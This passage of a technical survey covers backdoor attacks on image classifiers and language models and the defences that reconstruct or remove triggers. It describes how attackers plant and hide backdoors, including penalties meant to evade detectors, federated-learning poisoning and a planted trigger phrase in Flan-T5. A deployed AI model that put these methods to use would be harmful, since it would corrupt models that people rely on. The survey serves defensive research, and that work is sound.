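| What stays fixed | The original model and the size limit | The original model and the size limit | The distribution of triggers |
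| Data used for the repair | 5% of the clean training data | 5% of the clean training data | Clean training texts, plus poisoned texts to find the trigger |
| Average loss of clean accuracy | 1.6 points on CIFAR-10 with VGG19 | 4.3 points on CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18 | Main results compare it with rival methods, not with the model before repair |

The accuracy losses in the last row don't show that SAU preserves accuracy better than BI-BAU. For a BadNets backdoor on CIFAR-10, SAU lowered accuracy by 2.0 points in the tests by Wei and colleagues and by 5.2 points in *Rethinking Backdoor Adversarial Unlearning through the Lens of Catastrophic Forgetting*, although both papers used similar 18-layer networks and poisoned 10% of the data. In the second paper, which tested both methods on the same models, BI-BAU lowered accuracy less on average on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, while SAU lowered it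 less on traffic signs.

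## Triggers that change with the input

Neural Cleanse and I-BAU both search for one change that works on every image. An attacker can defeat this search with a trigger that alters each image differently. Three well-known attacks do so:

- In the input-aware attack (2020), a generator network draws a separate pattern for each image. Nguyen and Tran, who also invented WaNet, checked whether a pattern made for one image works on another, since a truly input-aware trigger shouldn't.
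- WaNet applies the same slight warp to every image, but the effect on a pixel depends on the pixels next to it.
- ISSBA, the invisible sample-specific attack of Li and colleagues, adds different faint noise to each image.

### Why one pattern is not enough

Suppose a warp shifts part of a picture one pixel to the left. A row with brightness 50, 50, 200, 200 becomes 50, 200, 200, 200, so the second pixel gets brighter by 150. In another picture the row is 200, 200, 50, 50 and becomes 200, 50, 50, 50, so the same pixel gets darker by 150. The two changes average to zero.

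More generally, suppose one image needs a change of +d and another needs −d. A fixed change δ has a total squared error of (δ − d)² + (δ + d)² = 2δ² + 2d² across the two images. This is smallest when δ is zero, so the best fixed change leaves both images as they are.

Neural Cleanse's stamping formula is slightly more flexible because it changes a pixel of brightness x by m·(Δ − x), which depends on x. To produce both changes in the example, it would need a pattern value Δ of 125 and a mask value m of 2, but a mask value can't exceed 1. The change also doesn't depend on neighbouring pixels, whereas a warp leaves a pixel of brightness 50 unchanged in a flat grey area and brightens it beside a white edge.

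The search can still return a pattern, because any pattern that produces the target label qualifies. But that pattern may be as large as the patterns found for clean labels, or work only on the images the defender used.

*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) tested Neural Cleanse on 60 CIFAR-10 models per attack, 20 for each of three network designs. Neural Cleanse flagged 56 of the BadNets models, 34 of the WaNet models and none of those with an input-aware trigger. TABOR, which adds penalties but keeps the single mask and pattern, flagged 27 WaNet models and also missed every input-aware one. The partial success on WaNet suggests that some of these networks also respond to a small fixed pattern. The comparison doesn't include ISSBA, so the case against Neural Cleanse for that attack rests on the argument above.

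### FeatureRE: a common effect inside the network

Different changes to the pixels can have the same effect on a network's internal features. For example, brightening one image and darkening another might both raise the same neuron's output to 7. *Rethinking the Reverse-engineering of Trojan Triggers* (Wang, Mei and colleagues, 2022) found that a trigger pushes some neurons to nearly the same values for every image. The paper's method, FeatureRE, searches for those values.

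The defender splits the model at its last convolutional layer and trains an image-to-image network to act as the trigger. Because this network receives the whole image, it can brighten one picture and darken the next. At the same time, the defender searches for a mask that selects some of the features. The defender averages the selected features over the transformed images and writes those averages into the features of clean images, which should make the rest of the model output the candidate label.

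Three limits keep the search from accepting just any change that works. The transformed images must stay close to the originals, the selected features must vary little between images, and the mask can cover at most about 5% of the features. The defender repeats the search for each candidate label and calls the model backdoored if the success rate exceeds 80% for any of them.

Given ten clean CIFAR-10 images per class, FeatureRE detected 18 of 20 WaNet models and 19 of 20 input-aware ones, with one false alarm among 20 clean models in each test. ABS detected 11 of the same WaNet models and 3 of the input-aware ones. On ImageNet photographs in 200 classes, FeatureRE detected four of five ISSBA models and correctly classified all five clean ones, but this sample is very small. Its accuracy fell sharply with fewer than ten images per class, which Wang and colleagues attribute to overfitting.

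FeatureRE depends on the backdoor's features being separate from the ordinary ones. An attacker who controls the training can add a penalty that mixes them. Adding this penalty reduced detection accuracy from 98% to 65%, where guessing would give 50%, but it also lowered the model's clean accuracy from 94% to 87%.

### UNICORN: a learned change of description

A trigger that changes the pixels of each image differently can still be constant when the images are described another way. Suppose an image has two pixels, and the trigger sets their average brightness to 120 without changing the difference between them. It brightens both pixels of (80, 100) by 30, giving (110, 130), but darkens both pixels of (130, 170) by 30, giving (100, 140). If each image is described by its average and difference instead, the trigger always sets the average to 120, which a mask and a pattern can represent.

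Wang, Mei and colleagues (2023), in *UNICORN*, search for such a description. ABS had used a small, fixed family of transformations to imitate photo filters, but here the defender learns the transformation. One network converts the image into the new description, the defender stamps a mask and pattern there, and a second network converts the result back. The search rewards the target label and has four constraints:

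- Without a stamp, the two networks together must return almost the original image.
- The mask may cover at most 10% of the new description.
- The triggered image must look similar to the original.
- The features that carry the trigger must still produce the target label when the defender combines them with the other features of a different image.

UNICORN's reconstruction of the WaNet trigger worked on 99.95% of CIFAR-10 images that the search had not used, compared with 61.90% for Neural Cleanse's. UNICORN detected 18 of 20 WaNet models and Neural Cleanse detected 8. Each method also wrongly flagged one of 20 clean models. On a different network, removing the last constraint reduced the WaNet trigger's success from 86% to 59%. Adding that constraint to Neural Cleanse raised its trigger's success only from 64% to 70% when the backdoor used a photo filter, so the wider search space is also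 necessary.

UNICORN takes 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse and still searches label by label. It also works only if one reversible transformation can turn the trigger into a small fixed patch. That is plausible for a filter or warp, but less so when a generator creates a new pattern for each image. In the *BAN* comparison, UNICORN detected 55 of 60 WaNet models and 44 of 60 input-aware ones. It also flagged 20 of 60 clean models, perhaps because a transformation flexible enough to imitate many triggers can also make a clean model predict some chosen label.

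### BTI-DBF: starting from the benign features

A defender can detect a backdoor this way without recovering its trigger. Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Efficient Backdoor Trigger Inversion via Decoupling Benign Features*, plotted the internal features of images with real and reconstructed input-aware triggers. The FeatureRE and UNICORN reconstructions lay far from the real ones, even though both methods work with features. Xu and colleagues attribute this to both methods having to guess the trigger's form and target label before separating the backdoor from everything else.

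BTI-DBF starts with clean images, which the defender has. The defender gives each internal feature a mask value between 0 and 1, chosen so that the model classifies clean images correctly from the features the mask keeps and wrongly from the rest. The defender then trains a generator to make changes of limited size to images, so that the kept features stay the same and the others change as much as possible. Neither step uses a target label, so the defender doesn't have to scan all the labels.

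Xu and colleagues found a flaw in the first step while developing BAN. If every mask value is 1, the kept part contains all the features and the model classifies correctly. The leftover part contains only zeros, so the model can't recognise anything from it. This mask meets both goals without separating benign features from backdoor ones. In one BadNets model, the mask values added up to 8,054 out of a possible 8,192.

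The original BTI-DBF detected 19 of 20 input-aware models but only 7 of 20 WaNet models, 5 of 20 BadNets models and none of 20 models with a blended trigger. Adding a penalty on mask size raised these counts to 20 for input-aware, 18 for WaNet, 18 for BadNets and 20 for blended triggers.

The corrected version still relies on benign and backdoor behaviour using different features at the chosen layer. The defender also has to set the size limit for the generator without knowing how strongly the attacker changes the image.

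### BAN: disturbing the neurons

BAN changes the model's weights instead of looking for a trigger. The defender multiplies the weights of each neuron by a number close to 1, choosing the numbers that cause the greatest loss on clean images. In a backdoored model, this tends to activate the neurons of the shortcut, so many of the resulting errors go to the target label, whereas a clean model's errors spread over many labels.

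The results vary a lot between random starts. Xu and colleagues therefore add a feature mask like BTI-DBF's, with the size penalty, and classify images from the leftover features of the disturbed model. If the predictions concentrate on one label, they call the model backdoored. For all-to-all attacks, they examine each class separately.

The table shows how many CIFAR-10 models each method flagged, out of 60 per column. The BTI-DBF row is for the corrected version.

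| Method | Clean models | BadNets | WaNet | Input-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0 | 56 | 34 | 0 |
| FeatureRE | 10 | 46 | 47 | 37 |
| UNICORN | 20 | 49 | 55 | 44 |
| BTI-DBF | 9 | 53 | 48 | 54 |
| BAN | 0 | 59 | 59 | 59 |

FeatureRE, UNICORN and BTI-DBF all did worse than Neural Cleanse on the simple BadNets square. Xu and colleagues suggest that a small patch has a weaker effect on the features than a warp or a generated pattern, so methods that look for strong effects can miss it. A defender who doesn't know the type of trigger therefore has reason to run more than one kind of search.

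BAN's near-perfect results come from its own developers, who also ran the rival methods. In their tests, FeatureRE detected 15 of 20 WaNet models, compared with 18 in its own paper on the same network design. BAN is fast, taking 56 seconds for a CIFAR-10 model compared with 298 for FeatureRE, but it produces no trigger for the defender to inspect or stamp on images. To repair a model, the defender fine-tunes it to label clean images correctly both with and without the disturbance. BAN also needs clean images, and its developers acknowledge that one fixed feature mask doesn't always separate benign and backdoor features correctly.

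### I-BAU on warps and generated patterns

I-BAU uses a single perturbation shared across inputs, so it should fail on these triggers as well. Zeng and colleagues tested it against four attacks that don't fit its formula, using one CIFAR-10 model for each.

| Attack | Attack success before | After I-BAU | Clean accuracy before | After I-BAU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaNet | 99.62% | 10.80% | 94.36% | 92.86% |
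| Input-aware | 99.20% | 9.58% | 87.28% | 86.46% |
| Semantic replacement | 100% | 0% | 83.82% | 82.12% |
| Hidden trigger, 20 rounds | 89.00% | 11.10% | 73.41% | 84.58% |
| Hidden trigger, 90 rounds | 89.00% | 0.23% | 73.41% | 84.06% |

Only the first two attacks change each image differently. In semantic replacement, the attacker swaps the whole image for one picture of Hello Kitty, so every triggered input is identical and a mask of ones would represent the trigger exactly. Despite its name, this attack is little like those that use natural objects in a scene as triggers. The hidden-trigger attack uses an ordinary patch as its trigger but conceals it during training by poisoning images with computed noise. This attack succeeded only 18.30% of the time with its original settings, so Zeng and colleagues roughly tripled the permitted noise to make the backdoor effective enough to be worth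 removing.

The WaNet and input-aware results are good if random guessing would give 10%, as Zeng and colleagues assume for CIFAR-10. However, they used a learning rate of 0.0001 for WaNet and 0.1 for semantic replacement, and a defender who didn't know the attack couldn't choose the rate to suit it.

In later tests by other groups, I-BAU also weakened these backdoors, but the size of the effect and the loss of accuracy varied. Wang and colleagues gave I-BAU 100 clean CIFAR-10 images when they compared it with FeatureRE. It reduced success rates to 6.84% for WaNet and 10.33% for the input-aware attack, similar to the original results, but accuracy fell by 4 to 5 points instead of about 1. On traffic signs, it cut WaNet's success rate to 0.86% and lowered accuracy by 7 points. In the tests by Wei and colleagues, both attacks still worked on about 26% of images.

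*LoRA as Oracle* (2026) reports a much larger loss of clean accuracy. I-BAU left a success rate of 8.3% and a clean accuracy of only 54.6%, averaged over BadNets, blended and WaNet triggers on several datasets. I-BAU and neural attention distillation lowered the accuracy of CIFAR-10 models without a backdoor by between 20 and 31 points on average, whereas the clean models that Xu, Xu and Zhu tested lost less than 6 points with I-BAU. The gap is probably due as much to the settings as to the method.

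### Removal without a good reconstruction

Zeng and colleagues didn't report how well plain fine-tuning works on the same WaNet and input-aware models. *BAN* included this control. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 network. Plain fine-tuning ran for 25 epochs on clean data equal to 5% of the training set.

| Planted trigger | Before | Plain fine-tuning | FeatureRE | BTI-DBF | BAN |
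|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 99.41% | 87.81% | 99.79% | 13.12% | 1.97% |
| Blended picture | 100% | 99.99% | 39.28% | 100% | 4.10% |
| WaNet | 99.37% | 1.10% | 0.03% | 4.89% | 0.91% |
| Input-aware | 97.88% | 0.46% | 0.00% | 1.59% | 1.48% |

The two triggers that are hardest to reconstruct were the easiest to remove. Plain fine-tuning, which uses no reconstructed trigger, almost eliminated them, so a low success rate after repair is little evidence of a good reconstruction. *LoRA as Oracle* argues that a trigger that changes the whole image relies on many of the features that clean images also use, so training on clean images alters the backdoor too. A small patch doesn't share those features, so its backdoor survives the training.

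This isn't a dependable rule. A trigger picture blended into the input also covers the whole image, yet fine-tuning had no effect on it here. Fine-tuning also failed against generated, image-specific triggers in tests by Song and colleagues. Differences in training could explain the conflicting results, but a defender can't know in advance which result to expect.

A repair can also work when the reconstructed image change looks wrong, provided it targets the right neurons. FeatureRE reverses the sign of the features it selects, without retraining the model. In its developers' own tests, this reduced the input-aware attack's success rate from 92.44% to 0.38%, while clean accuracy fell by 0.2 points. The defender has to locate the shortcut for this repair, but an exact copy of the trigger wouldn't improve it. The repair doesn't help when the search selects the wrong features, which may have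 happened with BadNets in the table.

### Choosing a repair from the size of the mask

*LoRA as Oracle* bases the repair on whether the reconstructed trigger is compact or diffuse. The defender identifies a likely target label, then reconstructs a trigger with the same kind of mask as Neural Cleanse and keeps the smallest of three attempts. If the mask is compact, the defender fine-tunes on the reconstructed trigger as in Neural Cleanse, but trains only a low-rank adapter (a small set of added weights) and leaves the original network fixed. If the mask is large and diffuse, the defender discards the pattern and fine-tunes on clean images. About 71% of the settings in the paper produced compact masks.

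Results for WaNet depended heavily on the network. On CIFAR-10, training the adapter on the reconstructed trigger reduced the attack's success rate from 87% to 7% in a ResNet-18 and from 95% to 13% in a VGG-19, but only from 98% to 92% in a DenseNet. According to the paper, the rule calls for clean fine-tuning when the adapter repair fails like this, but the breakdown by network covers only the adapter repair, so it doesn't show how many of these failures fine-tuning would fix.

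The defender can also repair the wrong label, which leaves the backdoor intact even if the repair runs as intended. In a test with Narcissus, an attack that adds a faint pattern across the whole image and leaves the poisoned images correctly labeled, the method produced four candidate labels for a ResNet-18. Removing the shortcut to the true target lowered the attack success rate by 54 points, while the same repair on each of the three wrong candidates lowered it by 0. However, the paper identifies the wrong candidates by measuring attack success and doesn't explain how a defender without the trigger would identify them.

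Mask size is also less reliable than the rule suggests. The paper's main text describes the masks for every label in the Narcissus models as large and diffuse, but its appendix describes them as compact, about 30 to 50 pixels out of 1,024, with success rates around 96%. If the appendix is right, every label had a small working pattern and the true target didn't stand out, so a compact mask would not prove that the defender had found the attacker's trigger.

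### Warning signs in the reconstruction

The simplest check a defender can make without the planted trigger is to set aside part of the clean set, reconstruct the trigger from the rest, and test it on the images set aside. In the *UNICORN* experiments, with ten clean images per class, Neural Cleanse's patterns worked on 92% of unseen images when the planted trigger was a patch, but on 62% for WaNet and 56% for a trigger that coarsens the image's colours. A large drop on unseen images means the search has fitted the defender's examples rather than found a general shortcut.

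The defender can also repeat the search from different random starts. If the mask moves around the image or the suspected label changes, the result is weak evidence for any particular trigger. In a VGG-19 with a Narcissus backdoor, one of the scores that *LoRA as Oracle* uses to find the target was −1.02, +0.74 and −0.57 with three ways of generating the test images, and averaging these values made the target look ordinary. A fixed trigger can also give unstable results, for example when a natural feature competes with it.

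A diffuse mask is a reason to doubt the reconstruction, but the defender can't tell from it whether the trigger is a warp, a generated pattern or a faint fixed blend. Clean labels also tend to need large masks, so the model may have no backdoor at all. If the defender fine-tunes on clean data anyway, the result can depend on when they stop. In one model from *LoRA as Oracle*, with a whole-image trigger designed to evade detection, the attack success rate swung between 0 and 100% from one epoch of repair to the next.

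## Semantic triggers and triggers that work on some classes only

A semantic trigger is something that ordinary pictures already contain, so the attacker doesn't have to alter the image, as they would with a warp or a generated pattern. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, the attacker makes an image classifier label certain cars as birds. The paper tests three triggers: green paint, racing stripes and a vertically striped wall behind the car. Anyone who photographs a green car can set off the first backdoor without knowing it exists.

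### Triggers that are already in the picture

In federated learning, many participants train copies of a model on their own data, and a server averages their changes into a shared model. In this attack, one participant trains their copy on green cars labelled as birds and scales up the resulting change so that averaging doesn't cancel it out. CIFAR-10 has only 30 pictures of green cars, 21 of cars with racing stripes and 12 of cars in front of striped walls, and the attacker trained on all but three of each. After a single malicious update, the backdoor worked nearly every time, although the 1,000 test images were rotated and cropped versions of the three remaining pictures.

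An attacker who wants more control can choose a feature that doesn't occur naturally, such as a hat that only they own. But a common object can be more useful. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* gives the example of an attacker who wants self-driving cars to read a certain advertisement as a stop sign. Without a backdoor, the attacker would have to alter hundreds of billboards.

Neural Cleanse is poorly suited to such a model because it searches for a small pattern that gives almost any image the target label. The trigger here is a green car, and coloring part of a cat green doesn't create one. Even among cars, the painted area has a different shape and position in each picture. The clean set doesn't help much either, because a random sample of 2,500 of CIFAR-10's 60,000 images would contain about one green car, and a single wrong answer looks like an ordinary mistake.

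The model may also need the feature for its normal task. If the target label is "frog", as in a later version of the attack, green helps the model recognise real frogs, so a defender who trains it to ignore green altogether could make it worse at recognising them.

Some semantic triggers are more compact. *Beyond Corner Patches* (2026) uses an image-editing model to add realistic black sunglasses to people in training photographs, so that a real pair can later act as the trigger. This blurs the distinction in *Hammer and Anvil* (2025) between artificial triggers, which the attacker adds, and semantic triggers, which exploit natural features. Sunglasses occupy roughly the same place in every aligned portrait, so a mask and pattern might approximate them better than they would approximate a car's colour.

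The defender would still have to get details such as the trigger's colour right. Herath, Zhao and Bagchi (2026), in *Color Matters*, used black and white versions of masks and sunglasses as triggers in a model that classifies hair colour. The trigger's colour significantly changed the attack success rate, even when the object, position and amount of poisoning stayed the same.

### Triggers that work on one class

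The green-car backdoor affects only the car class, because its trigger is a green car. An attacker can restrict an ordinary patch to one class by also stamping it on training images from other classes and leaving their labels correct. The network then learns to misclassify patched images only if they show, say, a seven.

Averaging over all classes hides such a trigger. Suppose the defender searches with 100 images from each of ten non-target classes, and ten images in each class show rain. The table gives the share of these images on which each of three kinds of trigger would work.

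| The trigger works on | All 1,000 images | The 100 images of the source class | The 100 rainy images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One source class | 10% | 100% | 10% |
| Rainy images of any class | 10% | 10% | 100% |

A planted trigger that works on only 10% of the images does not meet the 99% that Neural Cleanse requires, so the search continues until it finds a pattern that also works on the other nine classes. That pattern may be as large as the patterns found for clean labels.

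Searching each pair of source and target labels separately avoids this problem but takes many more searches. Wang and colleagues report that both detection and repair succeeded in their pairwise test on digits, but they planted a backdoor for only one pair.

ABS also assumes that a trigger works on every class, but Liu and colleagues tested it on triggers that don't. They planted ten triggers in one CIFAR-10 network, each of which made the network classify images of one class as the next. On average, the triggers worked on 93.7% of the images they were meant for. ABS normally needs one image per label, but they added five more to test each reconstructed trigger on its source class.

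ABS found nine of the ten triggers with a success rate of 100%, but the rate was only 17% for the trigger that turned horses into ships. A pattern resembling antlers also scored 100% for the deer label without any backdoor, so the score couldn't separate backdoored models from clean ones. A pattern for a single source class has to work on less varied images than one for all classes, which makes natural false alarms more likely.

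### Triggers that need a combination of features

A composite backdoor activates when features of two classes, such as cars and planes, appear together. In one version for handwritten digits, the model labels an image as 2 if it combines half of a 0 with half of a 1. Each half is an ordinary feature that the model needs, and neither activates the backdoor alone.

Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Watch Out! Simple Horizontal Class Backdoor Can Trivially Evade Defense*, combine a patch with a harmless feature that many classes share. For example, a white square changes the label of a traffic sign only if the picture also shows rain. They call this a horizontal class backdoor because the condition cuts across the classes. The attacker needs two kinds of poisoned image:

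- Rainy images with the square get the target label.
- Images with the square but no rain keep their correct labels, which teaches the network that the square isn't enough.

With 12% of the traffic-sign data poisoned, the square produced the target label on 98.9% of rainy images but only 1.1% of images without rain. Rain without the square produced it on 2.5%. Clean accuracy was 97.5%, compared with 98.2% for a clean model. The attack was less precise in face recognition, where the harmless feature was smiling. With the square present, it succeeded on 92.6% of smiling faces but also on 9.6% of faces without a smile.

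Neural Cleanse missed every horizontal backdoor in tests on traffic signs and faces. Ma and colleagues trained five models for each task and each way of planting the backdoor, and ran Neural Cleanse 20 times on each model. The average anomaly indices were between 1.55 and 1.72, below the detection threshold of 2, even though the trigger was a small white square, which Neural Cleanse normally finds. ABS also failed to detect the backdoors.

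Searching pairs of classes doesn't solve this problem, because most images of any one class lack the harmless feature. Ma and colleagues tested MOTH, which reconstructs triggers for selected pairs and trains the model so that images of each class are harder to turn into the other. In three of six settings, the attack still worked more than 91% of the time after this training. In the two face-recognition settings, the rate fell to about 50%, but clean accuracy fell by 11 to 12 points. In the remaining setting, which used traffic signs, MOTH removed the attack completely but reduced clean accuracy to 47.4%.

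A defender who suspected that rain was involved could search on rainy images only, and should then find the white square as easily as usual. But they would have to guess the feature, which could equally be snow, glasses or an open mouth.

The composite digit backdoor was easier to detect. Beatrix, which compares the internal features of clean and suspicious inputs, identified its target label and caught 87.3% of triggered images while flagging 5% of clean ones. Ma and colleagues usually missed their horizontal backdoors when they used the same detector. The composite attack also reduced clean accuracy to 86.1%, a clear warning sign on a task as easy as recognizing handwritten digits.

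### Finding semantic backdoors through neurons

*Neural Network Semantic Backdoor Detection and Mitigation* (Sun, Sun and colleagues, 2024) presents SODA, a method for detecting and mitigating semantic backdoors. Like ABS, SODA starts by changing the outputs of individual neurons. The paper's example is a digit classifier that labels an 8 on a blue background as a 3.

1. The defender runs clean images through the network and adds 1 to the output of one neuron in the last layer before the labels. They record the average change in each label's score and repeat this for every neuron. Adding a fixed amount also tests neurons that are inactive on clean images.
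2. Each label now has a list of how strongly every neuron affects it. The defender calculates how closely each list correlates with the average list for the other labels. In the example, the correlation is 0.45 for label 3 and between 0.60 and 0.74 for the others, so label 3 is the suspected target.
3. To find the source class, the defender looks for clean images that give the target label an unusually high score. The reasoning is that ordinary features of the source class, such as the shape of the 8, have also become evidence for the target.
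4. The defender takes clean images of the source class and changes them until the model gives them the target label. This search has no mask, so it can change the whole image.
5. The defender trains the model on clean images and about 100 of the changed ones, all with their original labels. An extra term pushes the changed images away from the target label. Only weights connected to the suspicious neurons can change.

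If the neurons feed directly into the label scores, adding 1 to a neuron changes each score by the weight connecting the two. SODA's first step then amounts to comparing the weights of different labels.

The third step gives a less clear result. In the example, images of 8 give label 3 an average score of 1.67, but images of 5 come close with 1.08. The digit 8 would have an anomaly index of only about 1.6 under the formula that Neural Cleanse uses for mask sizes. The published result therefore seems to depend on a lower threshold or a different version of the formula.

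Sun and colleagues tested 14 backdoored and 7 clean models on six image datasets. The triggers included green cars, plaid shirts, kangaroos on grass and traffic signs against dark backgrounds. SODA found the right source and target classes in all 14 backdoored models and flagged none of the clean ones, in at most three minutes per model. Neural Cleanse classified 13 of the backdoored models as clean, gave the wrong target class for the other one and flagged three clean models. K-Arm never found the right pair of source and target classes. Ex-Ray did better, giving nine backdoored models and none of the clean ones a probability above 50% of being backdoored.

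The table compares SODA's repair with four others, averaged over the 14 backdoored models. Before repair, the attacks succeeded 97.2% of the time.

| Repair | Attack success after | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SODA | 0% | 2.0 points |
| Neural attention distillation | 34% | 2.6 points |
| Pruning of sensitive neurons (ANP) | 52% | 1.9 points |
| Removal of misleading correlations (DFR) | 68% | 2.3 points |
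| MOTH | 92% | 11.1 points |

The attack success rates of zero are uncertain because semantic triggers are rare in the test data too. In the green-car experiments, every reported change in attack success is a multiple of one seventh, which suggests that the test used seven pictures. If none of seven attacks succeeds, the true success rate could still be as high as 35%, with 95% confidence. The comparison also leaves out plain fine-tuning on clean images, so it doesn't show how much the changed images contribute.

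Sun and colleagues also trained models with a penalty designed to hide the backdoor from SODA. The penalty worked only when it was so strong that clean accuracy fell below 22%. But all the attacks had one source class and one target class, so the results are weak evidence about features such as rain that appear in many classes.

### Planted association or ordinary bias?

Researchers disagree about whether the green-car attack is a backdoor. Wang and colleagues say a backdoor needs a trigger that works when added to arbitrary inputs. They treat a false association, such as a photograph of Barack Obama labelled as Bill Gates, as ordinary data poisoning. By that definition, the 14 models on which Neural Cleanse failed are outside its intended use. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* and Sun and colleagues use a broader definition, under which the attacker only needs to control the model's answer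 for inputs with a chosen feature.

Under the broader definition, a defender can't always tell a backdoor from an honest mistake by examining the model. If a careless annotator labels every green car as a frog, the training set is identical to the one an attacker would have produced, and the same training gives the same model. The defender could only tell the two cases apart by knowing the history of the data.

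Ordinary bias usually arises without anyone mislabelling data. A model that associates cows with grass, like the one in the TrojAI report, probably learned to do so because most cows in its training pictures really were on grass. The association helps on typical pictures, but it causes errors on cows at the beach, and an attacker could exploit it.

That is a good reason to repair a harmful association whatever its origin. The green-car error affects innocent users even if no attacker ever returns. The origin matters more when the defender decides whether to trust the supplier or look for other backdoors. The main argument against repairing everything is that the defender could lose a lot of accuracy without finding an attack, if some weaknesses between similar classes are inevitable, as the *EX-RAY* paper argues.

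Methods for correcting ordinary bias don't necessarily remove planted associations. DFR retrains the last layer to rely less on misleading correlations, but it reduced the attack success rate below 15% in only four of the 14 models. One likely reason is that the defender's clean images contain few or no examples that contradict the association, such as green cars labelled as cars.

Sun and colleagues checked whether SODA mistakes an unbalanced dataset for an attack. They trained four clean digit classifiers, one of them on data in which one class had only 1% as many images as each of the others, and SODA flagged none of the four. A more relevant test would use correctly labelled data with a misleading association rather than a rare class, such as images in which nearly all the cows are on grass.

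A loss of clean accuracy can also be hard to interpret in such a model. Suppose a test set has 95 cows on grass and 5 on a beach, and the model recognises all the cows on grass and none on the beach. After a repair, it relies on the animal's shape and recognises about 92% of each group. Its accuracy on cows falls from 95% to 92%, although it now recognises most of the cows it used to miss.

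## Text classifiers and language models

A defender can't apply the image search directly to text. The search brightens or darkens a pixel slightly and calculates whether that helps, but a word can't be changed slightly. A text trigger can also be a style or a topic, like the semantic triggers in images, and a model that writes free text has no list of labels to search.

### Why the image search fails on text

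A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It looks up each token in a table to get an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the token. The model's output changes smoothly with the embeddings, but tokens are separate items with nothing in between, so the defender can calculate how an embedding should change but not which token to try next.

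Trying every phrase would take too long. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, phrases of three tokens. At a million phrases a second, testing them all on one sentence would take about four years. Each extra token multiplies the number of phrases by 50,000.

Mask size has no direct counterpart in text either. Neural Cleanse can shrink a mask gradually, but a phrase can only shrink by whole tokens. Liu, Shen and colleagues explain in *PICCOLO* (2022) that starting with a long phrase and shortening it doesn't solve the problem, because a search that can choose many words can easily find a phrase that pushes every review towards one label, even in a clean model. The number of words is also a poor measure of how much a phrase changes a text, since adding the single word "not" can reverse the correct label.

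A trigger can be a sentence structure instead of a phrase. In an attack called Hidden Killer, for example, the attacker rewrites "there is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" as "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". A trigger can also be a pattern of word substitutions. In another attack, Combination Lock, the attacker replaces words with near-synonyms, such as "almost" with "practically".

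### Searching over mixtures of words

One way to avoid the lookup is to search for an embedding and then choose the nearest real word. Liu and colleagues describe a backdoored model whose trigger was the word "immensity". The search found an embedding that changed the label of all 20 test sentences, but the nearest word, "lankan", changed the label of only a quarter of them. The model's vocabulary had about 30,000 tokens, each represented by 768 numbers, so almost no possible embedding belongs to a real token.

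PICCOLO and a related method called DBS search over weighted mixtures of real words or tokens instead. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Constrained Optimization with Dynamic Bound-scaling for Effective NLP Backdoor Defense*, give each token j a score wⱼ, convert the scores to weights that add up to 1, and insert the weighted average of the tokens' embeddings eⱼ into the text:

αⱼ = exp(wⱼ/λ) / Σₖ exp(wₖ/λ), e = Σⱼ αⱼ·eⱼ

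The number λ is called the temperature. If three tokens have scores of 2, 1 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives them weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. A temperature of 0.2 gives the first token a weight of 0.993 and the others almost nothing. The mixture is a real token only if one weight is 1 and the rest are 0.

The approximation fails when a mixture of tokens produces the target label but none of those tokens does so alone. Suppose each embedding is a single number, with "lamp" at −1 and "river" at 1, and the model gives the target label for any value between −0.2 and 0.2. An equal mixture of the two words has the value 0 and gets the target label, but neither word does alone. The model was trained only on the values of real tokens, so its behaviour between them is arbitrary. Shen and colleagues found that a search at the default temperature reached extremely low losses in both clean and backdoored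 models, so the loss couldn't distinguish them.

A low temperature keeps the mixture close to a real token, but the search then tends to get stuck on words that don't work. DBS therefore starts with a high temperature and halves it whenever the loss is small. If the loss stays large, DBS multiplies the temperature by five, up to a limit of 2, and adds random noise to the scores. The defender can tell when the search is stuck because the planted trigger should have a small loss at any temperature.

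PICCOLO mixes whole words instead of tokens, which keeps the pieces of each word together. For example, the model splits "immensity" into "im", "men" and "sity". An earlier token-by-token search returned "im", "van" and "duty", which worked at most 70% of the time in any combination. In one TrojAI round, mixing whole words raised PICCOLO's accuracy from 82% to 91%, but it limits the search to about 7,000 common words.

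Long trigger phrases remain difficult to reconstruct. In one model with a seven-word trigger, no single word or pair of words activated the backdoor. The words "discern", "belief" and "commentator" activated it together, but PICCOLO's search ranked "commentator" only 330th. PICCOLO therefore doesn't require a complete trigger. It also checks whether the features that reveal a suspected word's presence are the ones the model relies on for the target label. This check can expose the backdoor but doesn't give the defender a working trigger for repair.

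On 3,839 models, PICCOLO achieved an AUC of around 0.9, compared with 0.70 and 0.53 for two earlier methods. DBS correctly classified between 90 and 95% of the hidden test models from three TrojAI rounds. Shen and colleagues also repaired 60 models by gradient ascent on the reconstructed triggers. Average attack success fell from at least 96% to between 3 and 9%, depending on the task, and clean accuracy fell by less than 2 points. As with BAERASER, a low attack success rate doesn't show that the model now classifies inputs containing the trigger correctly.

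DBS even separated clean models from those with Hidden Killer backdoors (95% accuracy) and Combination Lock backdoors (100%). Many Hidden Killer sentences start with words such as "when you" or "if it", so a word search may find part of the pattern. But the tests used only 20 backdoored and 20 clean models for each attack, and the reported thresholds seem to come from the same results, which would make the accuracies optimistic.

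Both methods also need a target label. *LMSanitator* (2023) found that they struggle to converge on task-agnostic backdoors, which an attacker plants in a general-purpose model before anyone has chosen its task or labels.

### Words that naturally favour a label

Some ordinary words act like triggers although nobody planted them. Adding "magnificent" to a bad review makes a clean classifier more likely to label it positive, and *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025) argues that a search for triggers should exclude such words. It is hard to decide how many words to exclude, because a long list may include the real trigger.

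Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this in *CSO-LLM* with a small Flan-T5 model that labels any review "positive" if it is followed by "Tell me seriously". When they ranked single tokens by how strongly they pushed negative reviews towards "positive", "Effective" came first and "seriously" 830th. Excluding every token that the model classifies as positive wouldn't help, because it would also exclude "seriously", which the model gives at least a 98% probability of being positive when it appears alone.

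CSO-LLM adapts class subspace orthogonalization, the method for suppressing a class's natural features in images. For a candidate phrase z, the defender minimises

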